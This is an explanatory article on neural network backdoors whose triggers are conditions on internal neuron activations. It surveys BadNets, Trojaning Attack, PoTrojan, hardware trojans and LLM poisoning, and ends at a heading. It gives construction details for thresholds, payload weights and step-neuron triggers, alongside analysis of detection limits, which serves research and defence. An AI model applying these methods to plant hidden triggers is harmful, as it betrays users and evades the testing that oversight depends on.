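# Neural network backdoors triggered by internal neuron activations

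## Background on neurons, thresholds and backdoors

A neural network backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. The model behaves normally until a particular condition (the *trigger*) holds, and then it gives an output chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. The part of the backdoor that changes the output is the *payload*. Many papers call backdoors "trojans". In most published backdoors, the trigger is a pattern in the input, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a prompt (an *input trigger*). In a smaller body of work, the backdoor switches on when certain neurons inside the network reach certain values (an *internal trigger*).

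### How a neuron computes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, and adds the products to get its *weighted sum*. It then adds its own constant, the bias, and applies a simple function to get its *activation*, the number it passes to the next layer. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

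Suppose three neurons feed a fourth. Their activations are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and the weights on the three connections are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.2. Adding a bias of −1.0 gives 0.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the second incoming activation rises from 1.0 to 2.0, the weighted sum drops to 0.8, ReLU receives −0.2, and the activation is 0. This neuron has a threshold of 1.0 because it outputs 0 unless its weighted sum exceeds that value. Any ReLU neuron with a negative bias tests a condition on the outputs of other neurons in this way, so such a condition needs no special mechanism.

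For a whole layer the same arithmetic reads

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations in layer $i$, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi$ is the function. The input itself is $a_0$. In a classifier, a last step turns the final activations into a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Training sets the weights and biases: an algorithm adjusts them until the outputs on labelled examples come close to the labels. After training they stay fixed, and in a plain network of this kind the input then determines every activation, which complicates any talk of an "internal" trigger.

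### BadNets, the ordinary case

The standard example of a backdoor has an input trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside company and gets back the trained weights. The user tests the model on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The easiest attack for a dishonest trainer would be to attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the user has fixed the architecture, so the trainer has to fit the detector into the weights of the original network.

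A trainer can plant such a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The trainer picks a share of the training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies the attacker's chosen wrong label and trains on the mixture. The usual training algorithm then finds weights that fit both the clean and the stamped images, so the finished classifier labels clean images correctly and assigns the attacker's label to images with the trigger.

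Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They built 90 backdoored networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network, which got 99.5% right. At most 0.09% of images with the pixel failed to get the attacker's label. In a variant that shifted every digit's label up by one, the attack worked with poisoned images making up a tenth of the training set.

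The results on traffic signs were more mixed. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network trained without a backdoor. But in the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work through a camera, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it does.

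Gu and colleagues then looked at activations in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network (the last of the layers that pick out visual features). Three groups of neurons appeared to be active only when the sticker was in the image, while the sticker left the other neurons unaffected. These groups still responded to the sticker after the network was retrained on Swedish signs, and the sticker cut accuracy on those signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. When the input weights of those neurons were multiplied by 20 before the retraining, accuracy on stickered signs fell further, to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. So even a backdoor with an input trigger works through an identifiable internal state. But Gu and colleagues found the neurons by averaging activations over images with and without a sticker they had designed themselves, and a user who has never seen the sticker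 has only the images without it.

### Who could plant a backdoor

The outside trainer is the most powerful attacker in the *BadNets* setting and can change the data, the training procedure or the weights directly. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists two other third parties, one who supplies the training data and one who supplies a ready-made model to a user who does no training.

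An attacker can insert a backdoor into a model that someone else trained. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), whose own attack adds a single neuron to an existing model, describes repackaging, in which someone downloads a sound model, inserts a backdoor and uploads the result under a slightly different name or as an unofficial reimplementation. Such uploads would not stand out, since 19 of the 50 most popular computer-vision models on one sharing site were third-party versions whose owners had no overlap with the original authors. An insider at the sharing site, or an employee with write access to a deployed model, could also insert a backdoor.

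Attackers can target the chip that runs a neural network as well as the software. Modern chips pass through design houses, factories, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and vendors of design tools, and *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) treats any of these parties as a possible attacker. In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) sort neural trojans by whether the attacker tampers with the dataset, the model, the software library, individual neurons or the hardware.

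Researchers have studied some of these routes more than others. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves out attacks that change weights or architecture directly, citing their inflexibility and "limited interest". Changing weights or architecture directly is a natural way to add a condition on chosen neurons to a finished model.

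Liu and colleagues surveyed 400 people to test the common assumption that somebody would notice the extra code in such attacks. The respondents were 199 machine-learning researchers, 91 practitioners, 75 students and 35 security researchers. Overall, 94.5% had used models from the internet or another third party. The share who said they would manually inspect such a model's source code was 44.6% among machine-learning researchers (margin of error 7 points), 21.8% among practitioners (10 points), 19.4% among students and 54.8% among security researchers. Some would adopt a model without any validation, including 22.0% of the machine-learning researchers and 27.6% of the practitioners.

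These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate responsible habits in surveys. Few security researchers answered, which gives their figure a margin of error of around 17 points. It therefore does not establish that they are more careful than the machine-learning researchers. The low figure for practitioners, who are the most likely to put a downloaded model into a product, is more reliable. Inspecting code can also miss problems, and a backdoor contained entirely in the weights, as in *BadNets*, leaves the code unchanged.

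### The hardware ancestry

Chip security researchers distinguished triggers from payloads before neural backdoors appeared. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Its trigger activates it, and its payload is the effect on the circuit once active. In a simple case, the payload is one switch on an encryption chip. The switch normally outputs the encrypted data, but once triggered it outputs the plaintext instead.

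Chip makers test their products before shipping, so an attacker wants a trigger condition that the tests will almost never meet. According to *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022), the trigger circuit usually takes signals from the surrounding design and activates on an unlikely sequence, which makes both accidental activation and discovery less likely. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on, so they must leave the chip's normal function unchanged to stay hidden. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) uses the same two-part description and classifies triggers by structure. A combinational trojan activates when certain internal signals take specific values at the same time. A sequential trojan activates after a series of events over many clock cycles, so it needs some form of memory, often a counter.

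Hardware researchers had also separated internal from external triggers by 2010. An internally triggered trojan responds to an event within the device, such as a counter reaching a preset value or the chip's temperature passing 55 °C. An externally triggered trojan responds to something that arrives from outside, such as a keystroke, a phrase in the incoming data or a signal from another component. The distinction is older than the neural literature that uses it, but it does not carry over neatly, because the activations of a plain neural network follow from its input, whereas a clock or temperature sensor can set off a hardware trojan whatever data the chip is processing. A trigger on activations is closer to a combinational trojan, which responds to the circuit's working signals, and those signals may depend on what a user typed. PoTrojan, a neural design whose trigger is a threshold on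 summed activations, works in much the same way, with neurons in place of wires.

### Three levels of access

Whether a defender can find a backdoor depends first on what they can observe. With *input access*, the lowest level, they see only the images or prompts on their way to the model, for example through a filter placed in front of it. With *query access*, they can also send the model inputs they choose and observe the outputs. A customer of a cloud service normally has this level of access, and the accuracy test that the *BadNets* user runs needs only this. *Internal access* adds the activations, weights and code. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine has internal access, whether or not they use it.

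Guo and colleagues make the same main distinction, calling a defence black-box if it has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it can use the weights and activation values. Internal access here also includes the code, because some attackers, including Liu and colleagues, alter the program that defines the network. It does not include the chip, where a trojan in the circuit can corrupt the calculation while leaving the honest developer's weights and code on disk unchanged.

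### How to judge a backdoor

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to activate the backdoor that produce the attacker's chosen output. For input triggers, Guo and colleagues compute it by adding the trigger to test inputs from every class except the target and counting how many the model assigns to the target. They exclude the target class because even a model without a backdoor would label most of those inputs correctly, so including them would inflate the rate.

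*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the backdoored model gets right. An attacker wants it to match the accuracy of an honestly trained model, since users are most likely to check this number.

The *accidental triggering rate* is the share of ordinary inputs that switch the backdoor on by chance. Guo and colleagues do not list it among the main goals of an attack, and it hardly matters when the trigger is a patch in a fixed position. Gu and colleagues verified that the bottom right corner was dark in all their clean digits. Nobody can tell by looking at an image whether it meets a condition on activations, so the rate has to be measured.

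Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. Suppose a backdoor switches on for one ordinary input in 10,000. It can lower clean accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and there is about a 37% chance that none of 10,000 independently drawn test inputs will trigger it. Even with a direct count, if a backdoor never switches on in $n$ ordinary inputs, the tester can rule out only rates above roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A backdoor that never switched on in 10,000 test inputs could still switch on 300 times a day in a service that handles a million inputs daily.

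## What makes a trigger internal

When a backdoor activates because certain neurons reach certain values, its builder may never have chosen a pattern in the input, so the usual definition of a trigger as such a pattern does not fit.

### The definition

A backdoor has an internal trigger if its builder made it fire when

$$g(a, s) \ge \theta$$

where $a$ is a set of activations of hidden neurons (those between the input and the output), $s$ is anything else that the network's state depends on, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Examples of $s$ are a random number, a word's position in a text, a value stored from an earlier step and a signal on the chip. The function $g$ combines all of this into one number. In the simplest designs $g$ is a weighted sum and $s$ plays no part. If two chosen neurons output 3.0 and 1.5, and $g$ gives them weights of 1 and 2, then $g$ is 6.0 and a backdoor with a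 threshold of 5 fires.

Other conditions fit the same form. A backdoor that fires only when a sum $z$ equals exactly 2 can use $g = -|z - 2|$ and a threshold of 0, since $g$ is negative for every other value of $z$. A backdoor that needs one activation $u$ to reach 4 and another activation $v$ to reach 1 can use $g = \min(u - 4, v - 1)$ and a threshold of 0.

The definition has to mention the builder because every backdoor works through activations. The sticker in *BadNets* activated identifiable groups of neurons, but the builder had specified only the stickered images and their labels. With an internal trigger, the builder specifies the condition on the activations, and the earlier layers of the host model determine which inputs meet it. The definition also has to exclude the input layer. A patch is a condition on pixel values, so if pixels counted as activations, every input trigger would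 be internal.

### Why the input still matters

An internal trigger can still depend on the input. In *PoTrojan*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018) list as a shortcoming that their design "could only be triggered by specific inputs", and Jin and colleagues describe PoTrojan as responding to a special input sequence. Jin and colleagues also write that neuron trojans, the class in which they put PoTrojan, reduce the reliance on triggers, which makes these trojans sound independent of the input.

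In a deterministic feed-forward network, nobody can design this shortcoming away. Such a network passes activations in one direction, from input to output, and takes no random steps, so $a = h(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $h$ stands for all the layers before the condition. With no $s$, the backdoor fires when $g(h(x)) \ge \theta$, and $x$ is the only thing in that expression that changes from one query to the next. Each input therefore fires the backdoor either every time or never. The inputs that fire it make up the *trigger set*:

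$$T = \{x : g(h(x)) \ge \theta\}$$

An attacker who wants the payload still has to supply a member of $T$. Replacing the internal condition with a complete list of $T$'s members would not change the model's behavior. The word "internal" describes where the builder defined the condition and where the network checks it.

The distinction is still useful, because the members of $T$ may have nothing visible in common. Suppose the input is four bits. Four hidden neurons each pass on one bit unchanged, and a fifth adds up their activations and fires when the sum is exactly 2. Six of the sixteen possible inputs fire it: 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100. Two of these, 0011 and 1100, differ in every position, so no bit has the same value in all six.

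A patch-style trigger on the same network might be "the first two bits are 1". Four inputs fire it (1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111), and an attacker can stamp those two bits onto any input. For the sum trigger, a stamp that leaves any bit free fails on at least half of all inputs, because changing that bit changes the sum by 1. The attacker has to look at the input first, because 0001 needs another 1 while 0111 has one too many.

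Whether a trigger is internal depends as much on its threshold as on its connections. Zou and colleagues give a four-bit toy example with a required sum of 4. Only 1111 meets that threshold, so their trigger looks just like a fixed pattern.

The sum of 2 is too easy an example in one way. The fifth neuron receives plain copies of the bits, so its condition is also a short rule about the input, "exactly two bits are 1." A neuron deep in an image classifier receives the output of many layers. There may be no shorter way to check whether an image meets that neuron's condition than to run those layers on the image, which is a problem for a defender who sees only the images.

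A large and varied trigger set does not prove that a trigger is internal, because input triggers can also have such sets, much larger than the builder intended. A trigger built to survive image compression or resizing has to work in slightly altered forms, so its set contains many near copies of the original. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report that the set also contains patterns that look quite different. They compare a backdoored network to a hash function, which maps many possible inputs to a limited range of outputs, except that the network is not designed to prevent collisions. They tested image classifiers with four standard backdoors, using defences that cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. They then searched for new patterns, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

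### When the same content fires only sometimes

The argument that each input either always or never fires the backdoor assumes that $s$ is absent or constant. If $s$ includes randomness, the same image can fire the backdoor on one query and not on the next. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes a backdoor of this kind, which fires when a random process silences a chosen neuron. If $s$ includes position, the same question can get a normal answer early in a conversation and the attacker's answer later. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model backdoor that works this way, firing once the input reaches a set length. The question is the same, but the whole input has changed because the conversation is longer. A network with memory can also respond differently to the same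 word depending on earlier steps. Hardware can also supply $s$. Jin and colleagues describe an attack that adds a switch to the circuit, which alters a neuron's output when the hardware triggers the switch.

Even a plain network can compute slightly different values on different machines, because chips and compilers round numbers differently. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) measured a similar effect on a small network that tells stop signs from speed limits, using a test image computed so that tampering with the network would strongly change its output. Storing the network's weights at a different precision changed the output probability for that image by about 0.000007, while a trojan changed it by 0.074. Rounding differences of this size would affect a threshold trigger only for inputs whose activation is almost exactly $\theta$. But if the trigger requires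 one exact value, they could affect every input that fires the backdoor, so an attack that works on the builder's machine may fail on the user's.

### A patch designed around a neuron

A backdoor can have an input trigger even when the attacker designs that trigger around an internal neuron. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), a different team from LoneNeuron's, consider an attacker who has downloaded a finished model but has none of its training data. The attacker picks a shape for the trigger patch, such as a logo, and then picks a neuron in a middle layer. The neuron must have strong connections to the layer before it, since weakly connected neurons are hard to influence from the input. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the pixels inside the shape until the neuron responds strongly. In their example of a face-recognition network, the neuron's activation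 is 0.1 for the plain logo and 10 for the finished, multicoloured one.

The attacker also needs images for retraining and generates them with the same kind of optimisation. For each person the network can recognise, this produces an artificial image that the network classifies as that person with high confidence. Most of these images look nothing like the person, but they work for retraining. The attacker uses each image twice, once without the patch and labelled as the original person, and once with the patch and labelled as the target, the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Retraining changes only the layers after the chosen neuron. It strengthens the path from that neuron to the target's label and weakens other paths to that label, so that the network does not start misidentifying ordinary faces as the target.

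Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five applications, including face, speech and age recognition. On average it added 2.35 percentage points of error on normal data, and 96.58% of stamped inputs from the original datasets produced the attacker's output. Designing the patch around a neuron was important to this result because an arbitrary logo has a small, uniform effect on most neurons, and retraining could hardly tie it to the target without damaging the model's normal behaviour.

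The trigger is still the patch. The attacker uses the target's name as the label for images stamped with the patch, and never sets a value that the neuron has to reach. The attacker uses the neuron to design a patch that the retrained network will respond to reliably.

### Neurons that merely respond to a trigger

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting with an arbitrary logo and looking for neurons whose activations changed by more than a set amount when they stamped it on most of the training images. They then strengthened the connections from those neurons to the output. On the face-recognition network, this gave 65% accuracy on clean images and 64% attack success on stamped ones, compared with 71.4% and 98.5% in one run of their final method. They attribute the lower figures to the logo being related to many neurons, none of which had a strong causal effect.

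A neuron that is active whenever a trigger is present may still contribute little to the payload. An investigator can check by forcing the neuron to its triggered value on a clean input and seeing whether the payload switches on, or by holding it at its normal value on a triggered input and seeing whether the payload stays off. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues amplified the sticker-sensitive neurons and found that the sticker did more damage. This was a rough version of the first test, and the result is some evidence that those neurons carried the backdoor.

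Several neurons may act together, so a failed test on one of them does not rule out the group. A neuron that passes both tests is part of the path from trigger to payload. That alone does not make the trigger internal, because even a backdoor trained to respond to a sticker depends on some neurons.

### Triggers on meaning or style

A trigger can also lack a fixed pattern because its builder defined it by meaning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which are specific tokens (words or pieces of words), from semantic triggers, which depend on what the text is about. In one of the paper's semantic attacks, the builder trains the model on prompts related to a political figure, paired with negative answers, and the model then describes that person negatively whenever the subject comes up. *A Systematic Review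 of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls such attacks concept poisons and gives examples of text rewritten to carry a concept such as "waitress".

If a backdoor fires on prompts about a politician, its builder has defined the trigger by a property of the text. The prompts may have no words in common, but a person can read one and judge whether it concerns the politician. The trigger would be internal if the builder instead found a neuron that tends to respond to the politician and made the payload fire when the neuron's activation reached 5. Any mismatch between the activation and the topic would then become part of the trigger. The backdoor would fire on an unrelated prompt that raised the activation to 6, but not on a prompt about the politician that raised it only to 4.

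The way a trigger is built can also mislead readers about whether it is internal. One of the syntactic attacks that Das and colleagues examine optimises a vector in the model's embedding layer, where the model turns tokens into numbers, and then adjusts the vectors of real tokens to match it. As with the patch built around a neuron, the attacker searches inside the network to make a trigger that goes in the input, in this case text typed into the prompt.

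Image triggers can be as diffuse as a topic. Wang and colleagues describe a backdoor that responds to a slight warping of the whole image, and another in which the attacker hides a string in each image, altering each one differently. Both are input triggers because the attacker defines them by a change to the image, even if that change is hard to see.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Salem and colleagues distinguish it from a backdoor by the attacker's access, because an adversarial example targets a finished model, while a backdoor attacker interferes with how the model is made. A network without a backdoor still has adversarial examples. They push its activations into unusual states, but nobody who built the network chose those states as a trigger.

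In a backdoored network the two are harder to separate. A standard search for an adversarial example adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen label, and it may exploit any weakness it finds. Abad and colleagues wanted to know when an input reaches the label by way of the backdoor, so they measured the average change that the original trigger makes to the activations at a chosen layer:

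$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average of the activations on clean images, and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ is the average on the same images with the trigger added. Dividing the difference by its length leaves only its direction. An input that moves the activations strongly along $d$ is probably triggering the backdoor.

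Abad and colleagues then searched for patterns that would both produce the attacker's label and move activations along $d$, and the search found working patterns. But a standard adversarial search towards the same label succeeded about as often, and its results could also line up with $d$. This suggests that an ordinary search can find a planted backdoor without aiming for it. The evidence is weaker for any single input, because $d$ is an average. Their "backdoor region" of activations also covers everything the classifier assigns to the target label, including genuine images of that class. An altered image and its wrong label are not enough to determine whether the error came from a backdoor or an ordinary weakness.

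### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker takes a trained image classifier and adds a payload that switches on when one hidden neuron's activation reaches 8. The attacker then computes an image patch that usually pushes the activation to 9 and has no other effect. This backdoor's trigger is internal because the payload depends only on that neuron's activation, although anyone who saw only the attacks would call it a patch backdoor. The payload also switches on for an unpatched image that pushes the activation to 8, but not for a patched image that leaves it at 7.

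Suppose the attacker trained the classifier on patched images, as in *BadNets*, and training routed the whole backdoor through that one neuron with the same threshold. This is an input trigger, since the attacker specified the patch and left the rest to training, even though the two networks could have identical weights and trigger sets. The label depends on how the attacker built the backdoor, which an inspector cannot always determine from the finished model alone. The trigger set is more useful than the label for predicting what the model will do.

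A network without a backdoor can also contain a neuron that looks like a dormant trigger. In a toy network with two hidden layers of five neurons, Docena and colleagues found one neuron that was never active over 1,000 inputs. None of those inputs met the condition that activates it, but if they were a fair sample, it could still be active on up to about 0.3% of similar inputs. A neuron that responds only to one rare breed of dog would also almost never be active on a dataset with few dogs.

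Neither neuron is a backdoor, because nobody has attached a payload to its rarely met condition. The silent neuron might push the model towards a wrong answer when it finally becomes active, but that would be an unplanned flaw, even though an attacker could exploit it with an adversarial example. If the attacker instead edits the neuron's outgoing weights so that it forces a chosen label, the neuron becomes an internal trigger, even though the condition that activates it hasn't changed.

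## PoTrojan and the trigger on summed activations

PoTrojan creates an internal trigger by adding new neurons to a finished model. Zou and colleagues published the design in February 2018 with equations and two toy examples, and added tests on two image classifiers in a December 2019 revision. PoTrojan is the clearest published case of a trigger on summed activations because the whole condition fits in one equation.

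The attacker is either a vendor or someone who tampers with a public model. The vendor trains a clean model, adds the trojan and delivers the result as compiled code or a custom chip, so the customer can only query it. Someone who downloads a public model can read and edit all of it, but has no training images of the class they want it to output. Both edit the model's files instead of retraining it. Minhui Zou, the first author, explained in The Register's *Creep learning* (2018) that this means adding values to the parameter files and changing the architecture code, which an attacker could not do remotely at the time.

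### A four-bit example

The first toy network converts a four-bit binary number to decimal. It has four input neurons (one per bit), five hidden neurons and one output neuron. Zou and colleagues trained it on all 16 possible inputs, and its outputs came close to the correct values. For example, it output 14.922 for 1111, which is 15 in decimal.

They then added a neuron T alongside the five hidden ones. All four connections from the input bits to T have a weight of 1, so T's weighted sum $Z$ is the number of 1s in the input. T uses a pulse function, which outputs 1 at a single value and 0 everywhere else:

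$$A_T = \begin{cases} 1, & Z = 4 \\ 0, & Z \neq 4 \end{cases}$$

The connection from T to the output neuron has a weight of −1, so T lowers the network's answer by 1 when it fires.

| Input | Sum $Z$ | T's activation | Answer without T | Answer with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | 3 | 0 | 7.094 | 7.094 |
| 1110 | 3 | 0 | 13.989 | 13.989 |
| 1111 | 4 | 1 | 14.922 | 13.922 |

The network now outputs 14 (after rounding) for 1111. Its outputs for the other 15 inputs stay the same because T adds 0 × −1 to them. This is an advantage over backdoors that need retraining, which usually shifts a model's outputs slightly on many inputs. PoTrojan can lower clean accuracy only if ordinary inputs trigger it.

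The second toy network does the same conversion, but as a classifier with 16 labels. T fires under the same condition, and its connection to the output for label 0 has a far larger weight than its connections to the other outputs. When T fires, the score for label 0 far exceeds the others, and the network labels 1111 as 0. The attacker can therefore choose a wrong answer that is far from the right one.

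T fires on one input in sixteen, far too often for a hidden trojan in a real product. T also sums the input bits themselves, so the toy trigger is not strictly internal. The same rule becomes a condition on activations when T takes its inputs from a hidden layer.

### Recording a threshold from one picture

In a large network, the attacker has no obvious number like 4 to use as the threshold. Zou and colleagues obtain one by choosing a picture, running the model on it and recording the activations in the layer before T. If that layer has $p$ neurons with activations $a_1, \dots, a_p$ for the chosen picture, and $w_1, \dots, w_p$ are the weights on their connections to T, the threshold is

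$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i w_i$$

For any later input, with activations $A_1, \dots, A_p$, T fires only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} A_i w_i = \theta$$

Suppose three neurons feed T with weights of 1, and the chosen picture gives them activations of 0.7, 0 and 2.1. The threshold is then their sum, 2.8. T fires whenever the attacker submits that picture again, as long as the computation gives the same result. It would also fire on a picture that gave 1.4, 1.4 and 0, since these add up to 2.8 too.

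Zou and colleagues argue that such coincidences are rare. Hidden neurons respond to features that help the model tell objects apart, so their activations should differ more between pictures than total brightness does. Even a picture similar to the chosen one would be unlikely to give exactly the same sum. The attacker could also combine several trojans to make the condition rarer still. In the 2018 version, they recommend a trigger picture that belongs to none of the model's classes, and predict that trojans in deeper layers would be less likely to fire by accident.

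This argument about how often coincidences happen is reasonable, but very different inputs could still meet the condition, as with the four-bit sum trigger. If one picture gives a sum of 2.5 and another gives 3.1, the sum must pass through 2.8 as the first picture fades smoothly into the second. Real pictures store brightness in whole-number steps, though, so the sum might jump past 2.8 without ever equalling it.

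### The three-neuron version

Neural networks do not normally use pulse functions, so Zou and colleagues also give a design built from binary step functions. A step neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least its threshold and 0 otherwise. Two step neurons test the summed activations, and a third, T, combines their outputs.

Let $z$ be the weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. The first step neuron receives $z$ and has a threshold of $\theta$, so it fires when $z \ge \theta$. The second has the same incoming weights with their signs reversed, so it receives $-z$. Its threshold is $-(\theta + \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a small positive number, and it fires when $-z \ge -(\theta + \sigma)$, which is the same as $z \le \theta + \sigma$. Both neurons have positive connections to T, and T's threshold is the total of those two connection weights. T therefore needs both of them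 to fire:

$$\theta \le z \le \theta + \sigma$$

With $\theta = 2.8$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a sum of 2.85 fires both step neurons and therefore T. A sum of 2.7 fires only the second step neuron, and a sum of 3.0 fires only the first.

Unlike an exact match, the band tolerates small errors, but only upward ones. The chosen picture's sum is $\theta$, the bottom of the band, so T still fires if another machine rounds the sum slightly up, but not if it rounds it down even slightly.

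In their tests, Zou and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.0001, which may be too small to create a band. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are at least 0.00012 apart above 1,024. A sum over thousands of activations can easily be that large, and then no other number fits between $\theta$ and $\theta + \sigma$, so the three-neuron version also tests for exact equality.

### How the payload changes the answer

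When T fires, it sends a 1 to every neuron in the next layer through its payload connections. Each connection adds its weight to the receiving neuron's weighted sum, so a weight of −1.7 lowers the sum by 1.7. The attacker can therefore choose the shift for each neuron in the next layer by setting its payload weight.

An attacker who has a picture of the target class can find the shift by subtraction. They run the original model on the trigger picture and record the next layer's weighted sums as a list, $\dot{Z}$. They then do the same with the target picture to get a second list, $\ddot{Z}$. The payload weights are the difference:

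$$\xi = \ddot{Z} - \dot{Z}$$

If the next layer has three neurons, their values might be (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) for the trigger picture and (0.3, 1.5, 0.5) for the target picture. The payload weights are then the differences, (−1.7, 2.5, 0). When the attacker submits the trigger picture, T adds these weights to the layer's values, which become (0.3, 1.5, 0.5). All later layers then produce the same values as they would for the target picture, so the model outputs the target picture's label with the same confidence.

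This works because each layer in the test models, AlexNet and VGG16, gets its inputs only from the layer before. Many newer networks have connections that skip layers, so overwriting one layer may not be enough, since information about the trigger picture can bypass it.

The shift is also specific to the trigger picture. If an unrelated picture fired T by accident, T would add the same numbers to a different starting list, and the result might not match the target or anything else the model recognises. Accidental firings could therefore produce varied errors, which might be harder to trace to a backdoor than the same wrong label each time.

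Zou and colleagues say the trojan adds a minimal number of neurons and connections. That holds for neurons, but the payload needs one weight for every value it shifts. VGG16's second layer has 64 grids of 224 by 224 values, about 3.2 million in total, so a trojan in the first layer that shifts each value separately would have to store that many payload weights.

An attacker without a target picture can search for a suitable list of weighted sums instead. The search starts from $\dot{Z}$ and runs only the later layers of the model. It compares the target label's probability, $\hat{V}$, with the desired probability, $V^*$:

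$$L = |V^* - \hat{V}|$$

Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how $L$ would respond to a small change in each weighted sum and adjusts the sums to reduce $L$, until $L$ is close to zero. Subtracting $\dot{Z}$ from the final sums gives the payload weights, as before.

Zou and colleagues adapted this search from Trojaning Attack, which used it to generate whole artificial images for retraining. PoTrojan's attacker needs only the internal activation values, even if no real image could produce them. The model's own weights stay fixed, which supports the claim that the method takes less computation than retraining.

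### Tests on AlexNet and VGG16

AlexNet and VGG16 are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet has 8 layers and VGG16 has 16. Zou and colleagues picked five trigger pictures at random from test images that neither model had trained on. For each picture, they built both versions of the trojan at every layer of both models, with all trigger weights equal to 1. This made 240 trojans (5 pictures × 2 versions × 24 layers).

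All 240 trojans fired on their own trigger pictures. This is a weak test, because each trojan's threshold came from its own trigger picture, so it is certain to fire if the software gives the same result twice. Zou and colleagues do not report testing the trojans on a second type of machine, or with resized or recompressed copies of the pictures.

They also ran 1,000 other pictures from the same test set through all 240 trojans, and no trojan fired. With 95% confidence, this rules out accidental triggering rates above about 0.3% for any one trojan. The 240,000 checks across all the trojans can't be treated as independent evidence for a much lower limit, because they all used the same 1,000 pictures, and a picture that resembles a trigger picture at one layer may well resemble it at the next.

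To estimate the risk more finely, Zou and colleagues measured the distance between the trigger picture's activations and those of each of the 1,000 ordinary pictures, then divided the average distance by the number of activations in the layer. By this measure, the best layers for avoiding accidental firing were layers 1 and 3 of AlexNet and layer 8 of VGG16. This does not fit the 2018 prediction that deeper layers are safer, which the revised version leaves out. If the layer numbers follow the paper's equations, a trojan in layer 1, one of the recommended places, would take its inputs directly from the pixels and so have an input trigger.

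The ranking is not very informative in any case. Accidental firing depends on the pictures closest to the trigger picture, and the average distance can be large even if a few pictures are very close. Layer size also distorts the measure. If activations typically differ by the same amount in two layers, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of activations, so dividing by the full number makes a layer with 100 times as many activations look ten times worse.

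### One sum or a whole grid

The equations describe a trojan that compares one number with one threshold. In the tests on AlexNet and VGG16, however, the neurons' outputs were "multi-dimension tensors", or grids of numbers, so Zou and colleagues made the thresholds and the trojans' functions multi-dimensional too. In an image classifier, such a grid typically records how strongly a feature appears at each position in the picture.

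They write that this does not affect the triggering mechanism at all, but it probably makes the condition much stricter. Suppose a grid has two positions and the trigger picture gives 3 and 1. A trojan that adds the values and has a threshold of 4 would also fire on a picture that gave 1 and 3, while a trojan that compares position by position would not. With thousands of positions, the second trojan would fire on almost no picture except the trigger.

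Zou and colleagues do not say how T combines the comparisons at different positions. If one matching position were enough, many ordinary pictures would probably have triggered the trojans, because ReLU sets many activations to exactly 0 and two zeros count as a match. No trojan fired by accident, which suggests that every position had to match.

The tests therefore provide little evidence about the single-sum trigger in the equations. Accidental firing could also be rare with that trigger. Suppose the sums for ordinary pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and $\theta$ is at the peak, where accidental firing is most likely. A band 0.0001 wide would then contain the sums of about 4 pictures in a million. A test with 1,000 pictures would almost certainly find none, so it could not distinguish this trojan from one that never fires by accident.

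### How well the payload worked

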